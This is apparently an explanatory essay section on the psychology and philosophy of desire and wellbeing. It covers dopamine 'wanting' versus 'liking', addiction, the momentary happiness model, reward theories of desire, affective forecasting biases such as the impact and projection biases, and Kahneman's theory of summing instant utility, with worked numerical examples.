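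Recordings of how dopamine neurons change as an animal learns are strong evidence for the prediction theory. Holton and Berridge think these recordings are misleading because the experimenters varied what the animals had learned but kept their bodily state constant. Wanting depends on both, so in those conditions it would follow learning exactly, and nobody could tell whether dopamine was tracking wanting or learning. When experimenters do vary the bodily state, they say, dopamine follows wanting much more closely than learning. This is a good reason to vary bodily state in experiments, but it doesn't show that dopamine has no role in training. Dopamine-depleted rats can learn some things, which leaves open how much a normal brain relies on dopamine to learn the rest.

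### Addiction as wanting without liking

Holton and Berridge use the distinction to defend a position between two views of addiction. One view is that addicts have a brain disease that takes away their control. The other is that taking the drug is an ordinary choice, which addicts make perhaps because they care too little about the future or underestimated how bad addiction would be.

The ordinary-choice view does not easily explain relapse. An addict who keeps using to avoid withdrawal should have less reason to use once withdrawal is over, and by then she knows better than anyone what addiction is like. Yet people who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to start using the drug than people who have never used it. Something associated with the drug usually triggers the relapse. Avoiding withdrawal also can't fully explain cocaine addiction, because cocaine is highly addictive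 but its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

Holton and Berridge describe addicts who see their drug as nasty and worthless, get no pleasure from it and expect none, but still want it intensely. They argue that the drug's effect on dopamine makes a person prone to desire it whenever the right cue appears. On their account, she wants the drug for its own sake, whatever she believes about how it will feel. That would explain why learning that it no longer feels good doesn't remove the desire. The desire also works more like an intention, and will lead her to act unless she stops it, even if she hasn't weighed it against her other desires.

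People with addictions can often resist their desires. Smokers wait until the end of a flight. Pilots and anaesthetists who face random drug tests, and dismissal if they fail, are very good at giving up, and most addicts recover by their mid-thirties. Holton and Berridge therefore treat addictive desires as very hard, though not impossible, to resist, which is compatible with holding people partly responsible for what they do.

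Addiction also complicates the idea of a present evaluation. The smoker whose craving was +60 had only one number for how the cigarette seemed to her. But an addict can feel a strong pull towards her drug and at the same time think it is disgusting. She could honestly say that she wants the drug or that she doesn't. Someone who advises her to follow her present preferences would have to say whether those include the pull.

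### Is wanting without liking really desire?

Some researchers are reluctant to separate wanting from liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, calls the dissociation "apparent". In this theory, genes or learning specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces an emotion when the animal gets it. Rolls thinks evolution would favour using one specification for both. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to agree in normal conditions, but a drug or an injury could still disturb one without the other.

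Carruthers accepts the experiments but disagrees about what wanting is. In his manuscript, he rejects the idea that an addict's craving is a habit, because people can usually stop a habit easily once they notice it, and stopping rarely upsets them. Addicts also want the drug itself and will snort it if they can't inject it. He finds craving closer to the urge to run from a bear, but that urge doesn't involve much planning, while addicts can plan elaborately to get a drug. He concludes that the addict has a goal, which her brain has adopted directly without her seeing anything good in it. The goal is not itself a feeling, and her distress comes from being unable to achieve it.

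Carruthers's later work leaves less room for desire without pleasure. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, his summary of part of his 2025 book, to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, because the brain's response to an imagined outcome becomes part of how the person pictures it. If so, nobody can desire a drug without finding something pleasant in the thought of it. Carruthers does allow that desires come with an automatic urge to move. *On Valence* (Carruthers 2023) explains that the brain's appraisal of a situation causes both the urge and the pleasure, so neither has to cause the other. But a simple urge can't explain all of addiction because, as he has pointed out himself, addicts plan.

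The dispute is partly about words, since Holton and Berridge also say that addictive desires work like intentions, which is close to calling them goals. But the dispute still affects what counts as a preference. Holton and Berridge think the addict desires the drug, however much she regrets it, while Carruthers thinks she pursues it without valuing it and that her present evaluation of it is negative. His view gives a clearer answer to someone advising her, but it does so by including pleasure in the definition of desire.

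### Happiness and prediction errors

The rat experiments measure reactions to a taste, but people also care about their mood. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) studied how mood responds to money. They gave 26 people £20 each and asked them to make 150 choices in a brain scanner, each between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, the participants rated their current happiness by moving a cursor along a scale, and the researchers converted each rating to a score from 0 to 100.

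By the end the participants had an average of £28.51, but they were no happier. Their average rating went from 60 to 54, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their happiness did move up and down a good deal along the way, and the following equation predicted its movements:

happiness = w₀ + w₁Σγᵏ CR + w₂Σγᵏ EV + w₃Σγᵏ RPE.

CR is a certain (guaranteed) reward the person chose. EV, the expected value, is the average payoff of a gamble she chose, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the amount she won minus that average. Each sum runs over past choices, and k is how many choices ago each one was. γ is a forgetting factor that averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five choices ago has about 8% of the effect of winning it just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). The weights w show how much each kind of event matters to the person, and w₀ is her baseline.

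Suppose w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 6 for each pound. (These weights are invented, but prediction errors also had the larger weight in the experiment.) A woman takes a gamble that pays either £2 or nothing, with an expected value of £1. If she wins, her happiness rises by 4 + 6 = 10. If she gets nothing, it changes by 4 − 6 = −2. If she instead takes a gamble that could cost her £2 or nothing, and she loses nothing, it changes by −4 + 6 = +2. She ends up with £0 in the last two cases, but her happiness falls when she could have won and rises when she could have lost.

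The model accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings on average, although the fit differed a lot between people. To check whether participants had lost track of their earnings, Rutledge and colleagues ran the task with 22 people who could always see their total. Those who earned more did become slightly happier this time, but the last ten choices were enough to explain it. In another version, 21 people saw only about half of the results of their gambles. Choosing a gamble with good prospects made them happier even if they never learned how it turned out. The largest test was a smartphone game that 18,420 people played for points instead of money. The researchers divided them into 92 groups, and expectations and prediction errors both had positive weights in every group.

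So a fully expected reward may improve someone's mood less than the same reward would as a surprise. If the woman in the drug example correctly expects the +80, that expectation could make the experience less elating. This extrapolates from small bets to a powerful drug, which might overwhelm any effect of expectation. Still, given the model, it is risky to treat a forecast of total reward as a forecast of happiness.

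Rutledge and colleagues' results don't show that dopamine itself causes happiness. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives many of the brain's dopamine signals, rose during events that people reported being happier after. But a direct test of whether this activity explained the link between events and happiness found no significant effect. When people rated their happiness, their ratings correlated with activity in a different region, the right anterior insula. The researchers also cite evidence that changing dopamine alone doesn't alter overall mood.

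Later research has extended the model to tasks where people must learn the odds. Dercon, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics*, asked 935 people to learn by trial and error which of two symbols was more often correct. A version of the model explained about 40% of the variation in their happiness, and did about as well for their ratings of confidence and engagement. It fitted best when it included a steady drift in mood over the session, which the 2014 equation leaves out. People taking antidepressants had a baseline happiness about 3.5 points higher than others with similar symptoms, and events affected their mood for longer. The researchers did not assign the drugs, so something else about these people may explain the differences.

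Dercon and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Blain and Rutledge that separated the likelihood of a reward from its size. Happiness responded most to surprises about likelihood, which participants had to learn, and less to information that affected their choices but taught them nothing lasting. Momentary happiness may therefore have more to do with learning than with how much reward a person gets.

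### Two reward theories of desire

Philosophers have also tried to locate desire in the reward system, but they disagree about which part. In their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that desiring something for its own sake is having a reward system that treats it as a reward when it arrives. A reward, in their sense, triggers a certain kind of learning. One of their examples is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he gets a step right. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, Juan wanted something the smile meant to him, such as his partner's approval.

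Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, places desire at an earlier stage of the reward system. On the account he shares with Arpaly and Schroeder, the system computes both the current reward and the reward expected next, and Pober identifies desire with the expectation. He imagines two people whose expectations are wrong. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child and finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the chocolate, even though his mouth was watering. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge wanted frog legs only after tasting them.

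Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that people often don't know what they want. Marge might always have wanted food that tastes like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Pober accepts this as a possible explanation, but his main argument is that desires make people act to get things, so they have to be active before the things arrive. The brain registers received reward only on arrival, which is too late to have made Homer go to the shop.

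Arpaly and Schroeder considered the expectation view and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a prediction and a desire can have the same content but differ in what a person should do with it. When it rains, someone who predicted a sunny day should change her mind about the weather, while someone who wanted a sunny day should do something about the rain if she can and otherwise be disappointed.

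Pober also distinguishes expectation from belief. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of expectation, whereas Marge's opinion that she would hate frog legs is only a belief. The +80 in the drug example is also a belief, so on Pober's theory it isn't a desire, and the woman doesn't desire the drug until her reward system has learned to expect something from it. Her present preference stays separate from the reward she would receive. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, if the drug would set off a strong positive learning signal, she may already want it, or want something it would give her. Her forecast would then be evidence about what she wants now, and her disgust could be misleading her about her own desires.

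The theories also differ on addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that addiction inflates the reward the brain expects without changing the reward it receives. The extra force behind an addict's behaviour is therefore not part of her desire for the drug, and they think this makes her less blameworthy. For Pober, the inflated expectation is the desire, so their argument fails, though he allows that there may be other reasons to blame her less. On Pober's theory, most of a smoker's craving would likewise be a present preference, whereas on Arpaly and Schroeder's it would be something added to her preferences.

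Pober takes his evidence about addiction from Berridge and Robinson, and acknowledges that he translates it into terms they reject. If Berridge is right that wanting isn't a prediction, Pober has identified desire with the wrong process. The salt experiment is also a problem for his account, which includes signals from the body in the computation of received reward but not of expected reward. This implies that the salt-deprived rats should have had no desire for the salt until they tasted it again. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the rats wanted the salt as soon as their bodies were short of it, because it would have been a reward from then on, but they would still need to explain why the rats went to the lever. Pober could let the body's needs affect expected reward too, but the expectation would then no longer reflect only what the animal had learned from experience.

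## How well do people predict what an experience will be like, and do they choose by the prediction?

Someone who chooses by predicted reward needs to foresee her own feelings, a skill psychologists call *affective forecasting*. They usually test it by asking people how they will feel after some event, then asking how they feel once it has happened. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. Their known mistakes are about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Much of the research covers fairly familiar events such as exams and elections, so forecasts about a drug the person has never tried could be worse.

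### The impact bias

People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them, which psychologists call the *impact bias*. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, found it in psychology students at the University of California, Irvine. Two weeks before an exam, the students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" during the week after getting their grade, on a scale from 1 to 9. They made separate predictions for getting the grade they expected, a lower one and a higher one. Two to seven days after getting their grades, they rated how happy they were feeling in general.

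Most of the students had been too optimistic about the exam: 60% expected a grade in the A range and only 18% got one. Among those who answered the questions in this standard form, 72 did worse than they expected. They had predicted a happiness of 4.42 after such a result but reported an average of 6.36. Only 11 students did better than expected, and they had predicted 8.27 but reported 6.55. Within a few days, the students were about equally happy whatever grade they got.

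People mispredict their feelings partly because they picture the event and forget everything else that will be going on. In an earlier study, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. They made smaller errors if they first considered what else would be on their minds after the game. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to what has happened.

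### What did people think they were predicting?

Levine and colleagues suspected that the usual procedure exaggerates the bias. A student who imagines getting a bad grade and is then asked how she will feel "in general" may think the question is about how she will feel about the grade. Later, the researchers ask about her general mood without mentioning the grade. Her two ratings could then differ even if she knows herself perfectly, because she was rating different feelings.

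In one study, 200 students imagined that their preferred candidate had just won a presidential election. Of those asked to predict their happiness in general, 75% said afterwards that they had taken the question to mean how happy they would feel when the result came to mind.

Some students in the exam study first predicted how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made them less likely to think that the general question was about the grade again. Among those who then got a disappointing grade, the average error was 0.63 points, compared with 1.94 in the standard version. The bias disappeared when students rated their feelings about the grade itself. Those with disappointing grades had predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04. A student could therefore feel bad about her grade and be fairly happy overall in the same week.

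The 2008 presidential election produced a similar pattern. Supporters of John McCain expected to be unhappy if Barack Obama won, and a few days after the election they were unhappy about his victory. But their general mood was much better than they had predicted.

These are averages, and an average can be right when many individuals are wrong. In the exam study, the correlation between students' predicted and actual feelings about their grades was only 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Levine and colleagues point out that "a lower grade than expected" could mean anything from a slight disappointment to a fail, which would weaken the correlation. The correlation for the election was 0.89, but that sample included supporters of both candidates, and you could predict a good deal about how someone felt afterwards just from knowing whom she supported. A meta-analysis by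 Mathieu and Gosling, which Levine and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies. So even when people forecast an event correctly on average, a person should still be cautious about her own forecast.

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They measured overestimation in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

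| What people reported | Straight after the event | After a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Their feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

People overestimated most when they later reported their general mood, possibly without thinking about the event.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, psychologists who had done much of the original research, disputed the analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted their claim, misclassifying studies, pooling conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoding some results. With Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the overestimate for feelings about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 when feelings were measured after a delay. When they were measured straight after the event, it rose from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without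 the most disputed studies.

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reply that their predicted pattern holds even with these corrections, with people overestimating most when they report their general mood after a delay. But an overestimate of 0.35 to 0.53 is too large to count as accurate forecasting, and the figures for feelings about the event come from only seven studies in each condition. The meta-analysis therefore leaves it unclear how well people predict the strength of a feeling.

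The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted even a couple of minutes. Wilson and Gilbert thought this made no sense because people would still be thinking about the event. Levine's group tested whether so short a delay matters, using a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted that reading the whole article would make them feel bad, with an average rating of 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the prediction. Those who watched a neutral video for two minutes between reading and rating averaged 2.93.

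The result supports counting two minutes as a delay, but it also limits what Levine and colleagues can claim. If two minutes of video can make a forecast look badly wrong, people accurately predict their feelings only for a short period, or for the moments when they think of the event again. Levine and colleagues accept that people often overestimate how long their feelings will last and how often they will think about the event.

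Wilson and Gilbert suggested that the two extra questions in the exam study may have made students think about the rest of their lives, which would reduce the bias even if no student had misunderstood the wording. Levine and colleagues answer that both questions were about the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about the grade just as much as the other students expected to. The wording therefore probably caused part of the bias, although some bias remained when the question was clear.

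The woman in the drug example should therefore ask what her +80 refers to. It could be about right for the strongest moment and much too high for her average mood over the following week, and either might matter to her choice. A few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, people's moods in electronic diaries were no different from before, yet the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger about the attacks. Levine and colleagues also mention parents whose child died years ago. These parents will not let their other children play in traffic just because they are told that their own general mood has recovered.

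### Projection bias

A person's present state can also distort her forecast. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They write u(c, s) for the utility a person gets from consuming c in state s, where her state is anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger or an addiction. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict this utility arrives at

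predicted utility = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. A person with an α of 0 predicts her future tastes correctly, while one with an α of 1 assumes that her tastes will not change.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to a man when he is hungry and 2 when he is full. Just after lunch, he chooses a snack to eat late in the afternoon, when he will be hungry. If α is 0.5, he predicts a value of

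0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

He realises that he will want the chocolate more than he does now, but he expects only half of the increase. This error can change his choice. If a banana is worth 8 to him when he is hungry and 6 when he is full, he predicts that it will be worth 7 and picks it, although he would have enjoyed the chocolate more. With these numbers, any α above one third leads to the same mistake.

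The formula shows how a person can unknowingly mix her present preferences into her prediction of a future experience.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), whose results Loewenstein and colleagues reprint, tested this with office workers. The workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later. The experimenters set both the time of the choice and the time of delivery to either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some snacks were healthy (apples and bananas) and others were unhealthy (such as crisps and Mars bars). The table shows how many workers chose an unhealthy snack.

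| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices people made when their present and future states matched as their true preferences. Those figures were 78% for hungry workers and 26% for full ones. On that assumption, the figure for full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon should have risen from 26% to 78%. It rose to 56%, a little over half of the way.

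The experiment recorded choices but not predictions, so its results have another possible explanation. A hungry worker might correctly predict that she will be full next week but still choose by her present preferences, picking the chocolate because it appeals to her now.

Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) tested predictions more directly by paying people for accurate ones. They gave some people a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for, and asked others how much they would pay for one. Owners wanted $6.37 on average, while buyers offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each group knew that the other valued the mug differently but underestimated the difference. These predictions were about other people, but in a related experiment, people also underestimated the price they themselves would want once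 they owned a mug.

*Projection bias*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, lists field tests involving catalogue orders, houses, cars and gym attendance. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang estimated that customers who ordered cold-weather clothing were about 4% more likely to return it if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. Cold weather seems to have made people overestimate how much they would want warm clothes later. The effect is small, but these customers were spending their own money on clothes they expected to keep.

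Projection bias could also help explain how some addictions begin. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to stop when she graduates. She knows that cigarettes are addictive but underestimates how much she will want them by then. The woman in the drug example could likewise correctly predict how the first dose would feel but underestimate how much she would want a second.

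### Life on dialysis

Healthy people also make poor forecasts about serious illness. Dialysis is a regular treatment in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In Sackett and Torrance (1978), people who were not patients predicted that long-term dialysis would give them a quality of life of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients rated their own at 0.56.

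The two groups might have meant different things by the same number. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because more precise scales made the gap larger. They also describe a study by Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) that followed the same people over time. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be in a year, with and without the operation. Those who received a transplant later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not reported a higher one.

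Another possible explanation is that healthy people think about the treatment and forget that patients also have friends, meals and hobbies. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tried several ways of making people consider the rest of a patient's life, but these people's estimates fell even further below the patients' own ratings. Asking people to think carefully about how patients adapt brought their estimates closer to those ratings, which suggests that underestimating adaptation is an important part of the error.

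For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave dialysis patients and a matched group of healthy people handheld computers that prompted them at intervals for a week to report their current mood. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group, which healthy people failed to anticipate when they imagined being on dialysis. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in mood. Patients may still see dialysis as more than a minor problem, since those in the 1978 study rated their quality of life well below that of perfect health.

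### Remembering pain

People base many of their forecasts on memories of similar experiences, and these memories can mislead them even when the experience was recent. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested this with cold water in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In a short trial, people kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which was painful. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

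The long trial included as much pain as the short one, plus another 30 seconds of it. A toy calculation shows how someone might still prefer the long one. Suppose the pain is 8 throughout the short trial and falls steadily from 8 to 5 during the last 30 seconds of the long one.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 8 × 60 = 480 | 480 + 6.5 × 30 = 675 |
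| Average of worst and final moments | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 | (8 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.5 |

The long trial involves more total pain than the short one, but the average of its worst and final moments is less painful. Kahneman and colleagues think people often judge a past experience by something like this average and give little weight to how long it lasted. Someone who only wanted to suffer less would be wrong to choose the long trial, but she could defend the choice if she also cared about how an experience ends for its own sake.

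People predict the strength of a feeling better than its duration. Levine and colleagues suggest that this may be because people remember the most intense part of an emotional experience more accurately than how long it lasted, so they have better information for predicting intensity.

### Asking someone who has been there

A person can predict how an experience will feel by imagining it or by asking someone who has had it. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) compared the two methods. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. They knew either what he looked like and what he had written in his profile, or only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Their predictions were more accurate with the other woman's rating. In another experiment, people predicted how they would feel after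 a peer evaluated them. Knowing how another person had felt after being evaluated helped them more than seeing the evaluation in advance. In both experiments, people wrongly believed that imagining the event would work better.

The advice came from people in the same social network, who probably had similar tastes. The woman in the drug example based her +80 partly on what users of the drug told her. But those people chose to take it and kept taking it, so the users she meets are less likely to include someone who tried it once and panicked. Using the drug may also have changed them, so that they now enjoy something she would not. She would learn more from people who were as reluctant as she is before they tried it, especially if they described the experience while it was happening, since the cold-water experiment shows how selective memories can be.

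The mood reports from dialysis patients are good evidence by this standard, because the patients were not on dialysis because they expected to like it, and they described their moods at the time. Healthy people could use these reports to predict how they would feel on dialysis, but they would need to know how long the patients had been on it. Someone in her first month might feel very different from someone who has had years to adapt.

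### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

A person could forecast her feelings perfectly and still choose something else. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 Americans to find out how often this happens: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample and students at Cornell University. They gave people imaginary choices between two options and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. (Some people answered only one of these questions.)

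One choice was between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but allowed only 6 hours. In Denver, 87% of those who answered both questions said they would choose the job they expected to be happier in. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the higher pay, and only 1% did the reverse. Random mistakes should not have produced mismatches that were nearly all in the same direction.

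Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions 83% of the time. The match was closest for trivial choices, such as between an apple and an orange, where only 5% of students who expected one to make them happier said they would take the other. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% went against their prediction, nearly all of them in favour of the practical career. In every scenario that offered more money in exchange for something else, more people chose the money than predicted it would make them happier.

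Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives, such as health, social life and physical comfort. They used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a 7-point scale, went with a 0.46-point rise in how strongly students favoured an option, on a 6-point scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over their lives and their family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. For the choice between interests and a career, though, the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

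The students' predicted happiness was by far the best guide to their choices, though it was much less reliable for the decisions they thought important. Some other researchers think that people who choose against their own predictions make a mistake by giving too much weight to reasons that sound sensible, such as higher pay. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any such choices they had made, only 7% said they had been mistaken, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they cared about their family's happiness or their long-term success as well as their own feelings. Whether they were right to care about these things depends partly on whether an experience is good for someone only because of how it feels.

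Weakness of will is another possible explanation, since a person can choose something that she wishes she wouldn't. Benjamin and colleagues asked many of the participants which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, the answer differed from the option they thought they would choose. The main results stayed the same when the researchers excluded those cases, and also when they analysed what people wanted themselves to choose.

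Asking each person about both choice and happiness may have widened the gap between the answers, because people could assume that the researchers wanted two different ones. When each person answered both questions, the share who chose an option differed from the share who expected it to make them happier by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In comparable surveys that put the two questions to separate groups, the average gap was smaller but still 7.4 points. The surveys also relied on imaginary choices, and people might act differently with a real job offer.

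The same researchers later studied how medical students in the United States make a real decision, ranking the hospital training programmes they hope to join. Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn't Everything* describes this research. The researchers compared the trade-offs in these choices with the trade-offs that affect happiness. People often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for one that serves other ideals or goals. Alex Rees-Jones, one of the researchers, has discussed the findings in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton.

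A person's present circumstances can also influence what she is willing to trade for happiness. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade off happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. Projection bias could produce this pattern if people find it hard to imagine how they would adapt to losing what they have. But people who care a great deal about their health may also look after it better, in which case their preferences led to their good health.

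## Is an experience good for someone because of how it feels at the time?

Some of the students would pick a practical career over one they expected to be happier in. If an experience is good for someone only because of how it feels, and these students' expectations were correct, they would be choosing a worse life for themselves. That choice might still be right, but only for the sake of other people.

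Pain is the best evidence that an experience is good or bad for someone because of how it feels at the time. Someone whose hand is in scalding water can tell that something bad is happening to her without consulting her preferences. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that a severely painful experience gives the person having it evidence that it is bad in some way. The amnesiac with the two toasters doesn't object to the one that shocks him, but it would be odd to conclude that the shock doesn't harm him.

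In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, the philosopher Kriegel discusses what philosophers call zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Suppose God tells you that you will become a zombie tomorrow, but that in return you will live for 900 years, own the world's largest collection of your favourite painter's work and write a book that transforms philosophy. Kriegel expects you to feel cheated, at least if you are thinking only about your own wellbeing. Nothing that happens to the zombie seems to be good or bad for it.

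If that is right, wellbeing requires experience, but it might also depend on other things. Kriegel himself thinks hedonism faces serious difficulties.

### Adding up moments

In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues set out a theory of how to evaluate an experience for someone who has already decided that experience is what matters. They did not try to prove that it is. The theory starts from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, as the person reports it at that moment, with zero as neutral. It derives an episode's *total utility* from the episode's utility profile alone, which is the record of instant utility from start to finish.

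Kahneman and colleagues propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The third axiom implies *separability*, which means that if one hour is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before and after it. The theory also assumes *time neutrality*, so that an hour of a given feeling contributes the same amount whenever it happens. Given some technical conditions, the axioms hold if and only if episodes rank in the order of

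total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero the value zero.

The proof starts by dividing a period into equal slots. By separability, what happens in one slot never changes the ranking of what could happen in another, and an older theorem shows that the total must then be a sum with one term for each slot. If an episode fills the first slot and the others are neutral, moving it to the second slot makes no difference by the first axiom, because only the position of the neutral time changes. Every slot must therefore use the same function v. As the length of the slots approaches zero, the sum becomes an integral.

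The function v is needed because the ratings might only rank moments. A pain of −5 is worse than a pain of −3, but we can't tell from the ratings alone how much worse. If an observer judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then v(−5) must be twice v(−3). If the ratings measure intensity on an even scale, a fourth axiom makes v unnecessary, and total utility is the integral of instant utility itself.

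Suppose the scale is even and the drug feels like +80 for six hours. For the next ten days, the woman feels slightly flat, at −3, for 16 waking hours a day.

| Period | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drug | 6 hours × 80 | +480 |
| The days after | 160 hours × −3 | −480 |
| Total | | 0 |

The ecstatic evening and the ten dull days after it cancel out, so an eleventh dull day would make the total negative. Her memory could mislead her about this. If she judges the experience in memory by the average of its best moment and its last, she will value it at (80 − 3) ÷ 2 = 38.5, whether there were ten dull days or twenty. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this neglect of duration helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

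They had found the same neglect of duration in a hospital. Patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, rated their discomfort every minute. Their later ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst and final moments, and only 0.03 with how long it had lasted. In a larger study of 682 patients, doctors left the tube in place for about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what had come before. These patients remembered the procedure as less bad than the others did. If discomfort is added up over time, as in the theory, they had been through more of it, although remembering it as less bad might make them more willing to return for an examination they need.

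Kahneman and colleagues say that one common argument against overruling people's choices, that people generally know what is good for them, is weaker than economists assume. They don't conclude that anyone should overrule those choices, and they consider the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power better arguments against doing so.

### Order, memory and the edges of an episode

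Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts both separability and time neutrality. In his example, the order in which John plays football and drinks a beer seems to matter a great deal. If he plays first, the game feels like 6 and the beer like 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer feels like 5 and running around with a full stomach feels like −3, for a total of 2.

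But the theory adds up feelings, not events. Kahneman and colleagues give a similar example: whether someone would rather walk or read in the afternoon depends on whether she played tennis that morning. The ratings are meant to reflect such effects, and in John's case they do, because the two days contain different feelings. A counterexample would need the same feelings in a different order. Some people think a life that starts badly and keeps improving is better than one with the same moments in reverse. They disagree with the theory, but the football example doesn't support their view.

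Mitrouchev argues against time neutrality with the example of a man who rates how he feels as −2 on the way to work and 7 when he gets home to his cat, and who thinks the −2 should get less weight than the 7. It isn't clear what the man means. If the morning matters less to him because it bothers him less, he should have given it a rating closer to zero. If the ratings are right and he gives mornings less weight just because they are mornings, he needs a reason, and Mitrouchev accepts that the man may not have one.

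Mitrouchev's other worry is that feelings may be the wrong thing to add up. Kahneman gave up on his own research programme, and said in a 2018 interview that people want to be satisfied with their lives as they remember them, not happy in the sense he had studied. Mitrouchev takes this to suggest that remembered utility should be the standard, and perhaps that economists should go back to judging people's welfare by their choices.

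Memories matter, since people enjoy some of them for years. The original theory can already count that enjoyment, because remembering is also an experience and has its own instant utility. A theory that counted only the memory of an experience would be much less attractive, because it would imply that shocking the amnesiac every morning for the rest of his life would not reduce his wellbeing.

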